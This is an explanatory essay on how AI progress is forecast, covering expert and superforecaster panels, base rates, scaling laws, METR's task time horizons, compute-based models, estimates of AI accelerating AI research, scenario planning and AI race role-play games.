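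Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and for explanations that persuaded others. They could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, so for distant questions they also asked participants to predict one another's answers.

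The experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts very little over months of argument. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

A Delphi round works well when one person knows a fact that the others lack, such as the new insurance rule. The two sides in the tournament probably differed less over facts than over how to reason about something that has never happened. A superforecaster can start from how rarely species as widespread as ours are wiped out, while an AI expert starts from what a very capable system might do. Four months of news couldn't settle which starting point was better. The two sides had listened to each other and still disagreed, so a failure to listen doesn't explain the disagreement.

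### A panel that answers again and again

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows the same people over time. It began in June 2025 and will continue through 2028. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the organizers reweight the public's answers to match the US population.

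A panel has two advantages over a series of surveys. When the average forecast changes, the organizers can check whether the same individuals changed their minds. The organizers also ask about events one or two years away, so the panel builds a track record before the longer-term questions are resolved.

Participants' written reasons can reveal disagreements that don't show in their numerical forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Some panelists attributed rapid construction to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn enough to justify it.

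#### A probability that wasn't one

Even an experienced organizer can misread its own question. In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so the organizers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress.

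The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but the Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Another expert, who thought rapid progress quite possible, could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would. Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the Institute changed its report to describe the figure as the expected share of panelists.

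#### What the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of Wave 8 of the LEAP survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

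For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same post instead describes AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition has no cost limit.

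The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it applies only if the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that agreement gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s.

Other forecasters expect very capable AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is narrower than LEAP's AGI, which has to cover every desk job at a reasonable cost. The LEAP answers are also six months older.

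LEAP's shorter-term forecasts differ more between groups. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Experts also expected the task length that AI can handle at this success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

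#### How expectations rose in nine months

Wave 8 repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities across a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium").

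Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

Forecasts generally drifted upward, with many exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Surveying new respondents in each wave could have shown the rise in the average, but not how many individuals had lowered their forecasts.

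### Who answers

The results of all these procedures depend on who agrees to take part. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% completed the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers guarded against a skewed sample by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially drawn to the survey.

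Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so fuller participation would probably have made the survey's forecast date earlier. People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, but that doesn't explain the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people.

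A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard University, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Two more years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event on AI catastrophe are also unusually likely to be worried about it.

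Experts' forecasts also vary with their employer, though the evidence is mixed. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at frontier developers were. Yet the first three LEAP waves showed no clear differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between those groups were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

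These findings are compatible because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at five of the leading AI companies. Employees of those companies see unreleased models, so their forecasts are worth considering. But they have also built their careers on the expectation that AI will matter enormously, and many own shares in the companies, which may bias their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a milder version of this concern about the whole field, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to become AI researchers.

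### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

AI researchers know how today's systems work and what their colleagues are about to try. But Grace and colleagues point out that researchers may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about non-technical influences on AI, such as investment and regulation. Researchers also get little practice at long-term forecasting. They find out within days whether an experiment worked, but may wait decades to learn whether a 2016 prediction that machines would do every task by 2061 was right.

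Researchers also seem to misjudge how much they disagree with one another. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those asked said they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, and only 10% said they disagreed a lot. Yet the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%, so many of them must have underestimated their disagreement.

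Superforecasters have forecasting practice that researchers lack, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works well when the world changes slowly but can mislead them about a technology with few precedents. In the first LEAP waves, when superforecasters and experts disagreed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By Wave 8, however, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

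AI Impacts argues that surveying researchers is still worthwhile because governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it. It recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need closer study. This is a good reason to use the surveys to learn whether researchers are worried and about what, but it doesn't justify basing plans on the difference between a forecast of 2047 and one of 2060.

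LEAP could eventually show whose judgment deserves more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panelists who did best on near-term questions and see what they believe about other topics, which is close to Cooke's idea. The ranking may partly reflect effort, since Todd, a panelist, describes his LEAP forecasts as rushed. It will also rest on questions about the next few years, and it will take much longer to learn whether accuracy about 2026 predicts accuracy about 2050.

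## Forecasting AI from trends and models

Anyone can change one assumption in a trend or model and rerun the forecast, which isn't possible with the reasons LEAP's panelists give for their forecasts. The simplest methods need only a count of past cases, while the most elaborate simulate AI research. The elaborate methods use more information about AI but also rest on more assumptions.

### Reference classes and base rates

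A reference class is a group of past cases similar to the one a forecaster cares about, and the base rate is how often the event occurred in that group. To forecast how quickly hospitals will replace their sepsis software, for example, a forecaster could look up how long they kept earlier clinical software. This assumes that the new case is typical of the group.

AGI has no past cases, so forecasters can only count the time that has passed without it. Laplace's rule of succession, an old result in probability theory, covers events that have never happened. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is:

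m / (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956. If AGI hasn't arrived in the 70 years since, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 24/95, or 25%, that it will arrive by the end of 2050. But a forecaster could just as well start counting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. That leaves only 14 years without AGI and raises the chance to 24/39, or 62%.

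The rule also treats all years alike, although companies now spend far more on AI in a year than the whole field did in the 1960s. Counting dollars instead of years would make AGI look even closer. A base rate is therefore most useful as a check on extreme confidence. Someone who gives AGI a 1% or a 99% chance by 2050 needs strong evidence to depart so far from both base-rate estimates.

### Scaling laws

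Developers can predict one property of a new language model quite well before they train it. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly guesses the next word of a text. Its error on each guess is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct word. A probability of 25% gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 30% gives 1.20. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the average error falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers use more computing power. A common form of the law is:

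L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Here *C* is the number of computing operations used in training, and *L∞* is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the constants *a* and *b* by training smaller models. With *b* = 0.05, close to an early estimate for language models, using ten times as much computing power reduces the error above *L∞* by 11%. Halving that error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power.

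*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts the regularity of scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Forecasters who use these laws must still assume that the same trend will hold beyond the largest model so far, and that developers will keep finding enough money, chips and data to continue scaling.

Even a perfect forecast of this error would not be enough to predict when a model will acquire a given skill. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so it could fall because the model got better at chemistry or at French spelling. Success on long tasks also responds unevenly to small gains in accuracy. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, finishes 0.5% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 8%, and at 99% it finishes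 61%. To predict when that jump will happen, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the task has and how accuracy on each step depends on the average error, and the scaling law includes neither.

Developers also improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A model can gain skills this way without getting better at predicting text.

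### Why benchmark curves flatten

Forecasters can also extrapolate benchmark scores directly, without first forecasting prediction error, but scores can't exceed 100%, so every curve has to flatten. Suppose the odds of a correct answer quadruple every six months. The score would go from 5% to 17%, 46%, 77%, 93% and 98%. A straight line through the middle scores would pass 100% within months, even though the odds kept growing at the same rate. Scores near 100% hardly separate good models from better ones, because the remaining errors come from a few very hard questions and from mistakes in the answer key.

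Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Some scores are also too high because the test questions leaked into the models' training data.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that harder benchmarks can take over as models master the older ones. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks, and Epoch sees a faster trend from early 2024. The index relies on the assumption that a single number can summarize what a model is good at, and its points have no everyday meaning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them,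 including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it has only an estimate of the human time. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the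 human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

A horizon describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an AI agent works on it, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

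In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and about 131 days for models released since 2023.

### When will AI manage an eight-hour task?

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after *t* months is:

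H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If a horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. On April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Eight months later, it would be 1.5 × 2^(8/7), or about 3.3 hours, with a seven-month doubling time, and 1.5 × 2^(8/4), or 6 hours, with a four-month doubling time.

Reaching eight hours takes log₂(8/1.5), or 2.4, doublings. That is 17 months at the slower rate and just under 10 at the faster one. The starting point matters about as much as the rate. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes:

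| Doubling time | Eight hours reached, starting from 1.5 hours on April 20 | Eight hours reached, starting from 3.1 hours on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| Four months | February 2027 | October 2026 |

LEAP's experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. Combined with their median answer of 2030, that forecast implies that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to between two and three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect this slowdown, while others may have found it hard to think in exponentials.

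METR published its latest figures on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

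The 40-hour week presumably refers to 50% success, the rate METR usually headlines. It can be roughly compared with the 80% figures. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, eight times the longest 80% horizon in April, which was 1.5 hours. If that ratio still holds, 40 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%. A four-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 5 hours on November 20, and a seven-month doubling time gives 3. The faster trend fits better, though the ratio may have changed and METR has added longer tasks.

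In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revises a forecast based on this kind of extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made the forecast in January 2026, starting from the five-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she forecast 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. By March, she had concluded from the estimate for Opus 4.6 that her forecast was much too low. But that estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks and few long ones remained to test it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

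### Objections to the measurement

The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. This change of 1.2 doublings would shift the date for an eight-hour task by about five months at the faster doubling rate and eight months at the slower one.

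Equal multiples of human time may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons may have grown quickly while models passed through this range partly because the longer tasks in it were barely harder. Recent growth is harder to explain this way, because the best models had left the range by early 2025.

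The choice of tasks has a larger effect than either problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. By these estimates, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of around 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the company work.

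METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions, can be scored by a computer, and don't require negotiating with colleagues. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

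Naam (2026) makes the harshest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

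Naam's METR-style figures are converted from ECI scores and may be too high, but even a five-hour horizon would be 25 times OpenAI's. A better reason for caution is that real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as given. If one internal task in five is like that, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. This could explain much of the difference between Naam's ratios and Redwood Research's factor of two or three, which is for 50% success. It would not explain why OpenAI's horizon grew so slowly between June and October, unless the staff were also giving their models harder work.

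### Biological anchors

Unlike a trend in horizons, models based on computing power include an account of what causes the progress. The best-known early one is Cotra's report on biological anchors, which she wrote in 2020 at the grant maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using biology to set the range.

Cotra's low anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. This is about 10²⁴ operations, assuming roughly 10¹⁵ per second for a billion seconds (32 years), and doesn't allow for machines learning less efficiently than children. Her high anchor was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors fell in between. She then projected hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford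 each amount. Weighting the anchors by plausibility gave a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

Her inputs were explicit, so critics could replace any they disagreed with. But the anchors span a factor of 10¹⁷, so the median depended heavily on how she weighted them. The approach also assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Developers have since passed the unadjusted low anchor, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 2020 model also assumed that AI would do little to speed up its own development.

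### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model around that missing feedback. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The main inputs are the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers, how well AI can code, how well it chooses experiments (its "research taste"), and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

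In the model, better AI writes more of the code and picks better experiments, so researchers improve the algorithms faster. Effective compute then grows faster, which makes the next AI more capable than it would otherwise have been, and the loop repeats. Several things slow the loop down. Experiments need computing power, each improvement takes more work than the last, and developers have to train a new AI system before it can help them.

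The forecasters originally used METR's time horizons to set the pace of the first stage. They came to distrust this method because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace programmers. Since August 2026 they have given most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. He thought AI could replace a company's programmers at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Companies mostly estimate their uplift by asking their own staff, and a starting value of 1.2 instead of 2 would lengthen the forecast to 33 months.

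Those surveys are weak evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. It has since begun testing uplift by experiment. In the pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked for eight hours to speed up a training program, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares two AI models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster either makes a researcher than working without AI.

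### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published a more direct measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had over the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

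AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The actual finding is narrower, because the index behind it covers well-specified tasks. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's confidence rested largely on other evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the inference that AI caused the index to rise faster.

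If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must speed up by more than the total. Suppose computing power contributes 1 unit of growth a year and algorithms contribute 2. Doubling the total from 3 to 6 would require algorithms to contribute 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before.

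Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumes, progress grows with the square root of labor, so a 2.5-fold increase in progress requires about six times the labor. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because ideas become harder to find, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The similarity is encouraging, but Cotra assumes equal importance for convenience, and a different assumption could easily halve or double her estimate.

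### From 2029 to 2027 in three months

The first version of the AI Futures Model, in December 2025, put the full automation of coding several years later than the group's previous model had. Its forecast dates moved earlier during 2026, though only slightly in August, when Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On November 10, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

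They took METR's figures to mean that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a factor by November. They then tried several ways of dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
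| Extend the growth in self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both, so a single error could move several of them together. The last method also keeps only a small, unusual fraction of the simulated futures and depends on the model describing those correctly. But when an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. The forecasters looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted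 dates moved later.

Forecasters should change their minds when they see strong evidence of an event they thought unlikely, so a large revision doesn't prove that their forecasting was bad. The group also published its assumptions clearly enough for others to see what had surprised it. But the revision does show how weakly supported the earlier dates were. One report about one company, with most of the key evidence redacted, moved a central estimate by more than a year, and the next report could move it back just as far. Using the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. These models are more useful for identifying what to measure, such as the speed-up from AI, than for predicting a month to plan around.

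### What could break the extrapolation

Past data cannot rule out a slowdown. METR fits an exponential to the growth in time horizons because it has seen no sign of leveling off, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Critics therefore base their arguments on what causes the growth.

A limited supply of computing power could slow the growth of AI time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis that put their recent doubling time at about three and a half months, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which can't continue once the share is large. Going from 1% of a computing budget to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that a developer can at most double the amount without a bigger budget. Bigger budgets would require more chips,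 data centers and electricity, which take years to add. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

Suitable training data may also run short. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way, and the result may take months to judge. If AI can't learn research taste from quick feedback, the loop in the AI Futures Model will be weaker than recent growth suggests.

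Organizations also have delays, such as training runs that take weeks, decisions that wait for a meeting, and safety tests before a release. Suppose 30% of the time it takes to develop a model goes to steps that AI can't shorten. Speeding up everything else tenfold would make the whole process 2.7 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's square-root calculation has no such ceiling, because it assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for scarce computing power. The two assumptions give similar answers for a doubling of speed but very different ones for a tenfold increase. If the ceiling exists, progress at Anthropic will level off even as its staff report ever larger gains from AI.

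## Scenarios, role-play and combined methods

Even if the AI Futures forecasters are right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a government would still not know whether one company or five will have it, whether criminals will be able to download it, or whether employers will use it to cut staff or to produce more with the same staff. These outcomes depend on decisions that companies, governments and users have yet to make. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers dates alone an undesirable form of AI forecast. People planning for the effects also need accounts of how events might unfold and how their own choices could change them.

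### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario planning grew out of military war games. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and the oil company Shell popularized it in business in the 1970s. Planners pick the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine their possible values, and discard the combinations that make no sense. They then write a consistent story for each remaining combination and test their plans against every story.

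The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a version of this method for a set of scenarios about advanced AI that it finished in April 2025. Its staff cut an initial list of 25 factors to nine by dropping those that were mostly causes or consequences of others. They left out job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how well AI can work without supervision. They turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition. One question is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

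The planners began with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. They judged that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research, and that rule alone eliminated a quarter of the combinations. They sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote each one out year by year. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then commented on the drafts. The planners had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the final set includes both endings.

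The planners also removed some futures they considered plausible. They left out the case in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore cannot infer how likely a bad outcome is from the number of bad outcomes in the set.

### Testing a plan against each scenario

In a hypothetical example of the last step, a hospital is choosing between a discounted ten-year contract for its sepsis software and a series of one-year contracts. The two uncertain forces are how fast AI improves and how fast regulators approve new products.

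| Scenario | Ten-year contract | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | Saves money | Cost more, with little to switch to |
| AI improves fast, approvals are fast | Leaves the hospital with outdated software | Let the hospital switch |
| AI improves fast, approvals are slow | Saves money, since no better product is on sale yet | Cost more, with nothing to switch to |

Neither plan is best in every scenario, but a long contract with a right to leave early would do fairly well in all of them. The hospital could have worked this out without deciding which scenario was most likely.

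The example also shows why planners should test combinations of factors. Fast progress in AI is a reason to avoid the long contract only if regulators keep up. In a post on scenario planning, the AI governance research group Convergence Analysis discusses a paper by Hua and Belfield on how well EU competition law would work in different AI futures. Hua and Belfield's five factors had 486 combinations, too many to examine by hand, so they mostly considered one factor at a time and could have missed effects that depend on several factors together. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors with more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts and a computer to find four representative clusters, which are only as predictive as those forecasts.

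### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single course of events in detail. A fictional American company automates its AI research while racing against China, and the story splits into two endings only at a late decision about whether to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had written a similar single-path story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. The Centre for Future Generations drew on the 2021 story when choosing which factors to track.

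Writing one long scenario forces authors to explain how each step leads to the next and to commit to dates that others can check. Ten shorter scenarios cover more possibilities, so they are better for testing a plan.

Detail also often makes a story more convincing, even though each added step makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). Readers may find it easier to believe that spies will bribe an engineer and steal an AI model than that spies will steal a model at all, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

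Planners reply that a scenario is meant to test plans and doesn't have to come true. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AI scenarios to military planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

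This is a good defense of preparations that are cheap or that help in many futures, like the hospital's exit clause. It is weaker when a plan is expensive, or helps in one future and does harm in another. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, and that planners must then judge which scenarios are more likely, which again requires forecasts.

### Role-play

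Scenario writers decide what every government and company does, whereas in a role-play exercise players make those decisions and have to deal with one another's reactions. The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three of its authors learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

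A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides how to spend its AI research effort. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. The players have included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as many students. In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

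After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with an account of the main events and ratings of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, but this happened for only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, each facilitator reviewed the forms from their own games and listed what they had learned, and they then sorted the lists together. The findings are therefore mostly experienced facilitators' recollections, with few exact counts.

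The facilitators report that players very often stole AI models or research secrets, and that the victims sometimes found out only near the end. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get its chip factories. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to cooperate. The facilitators came away much more worried that competition over AI could lead to war.

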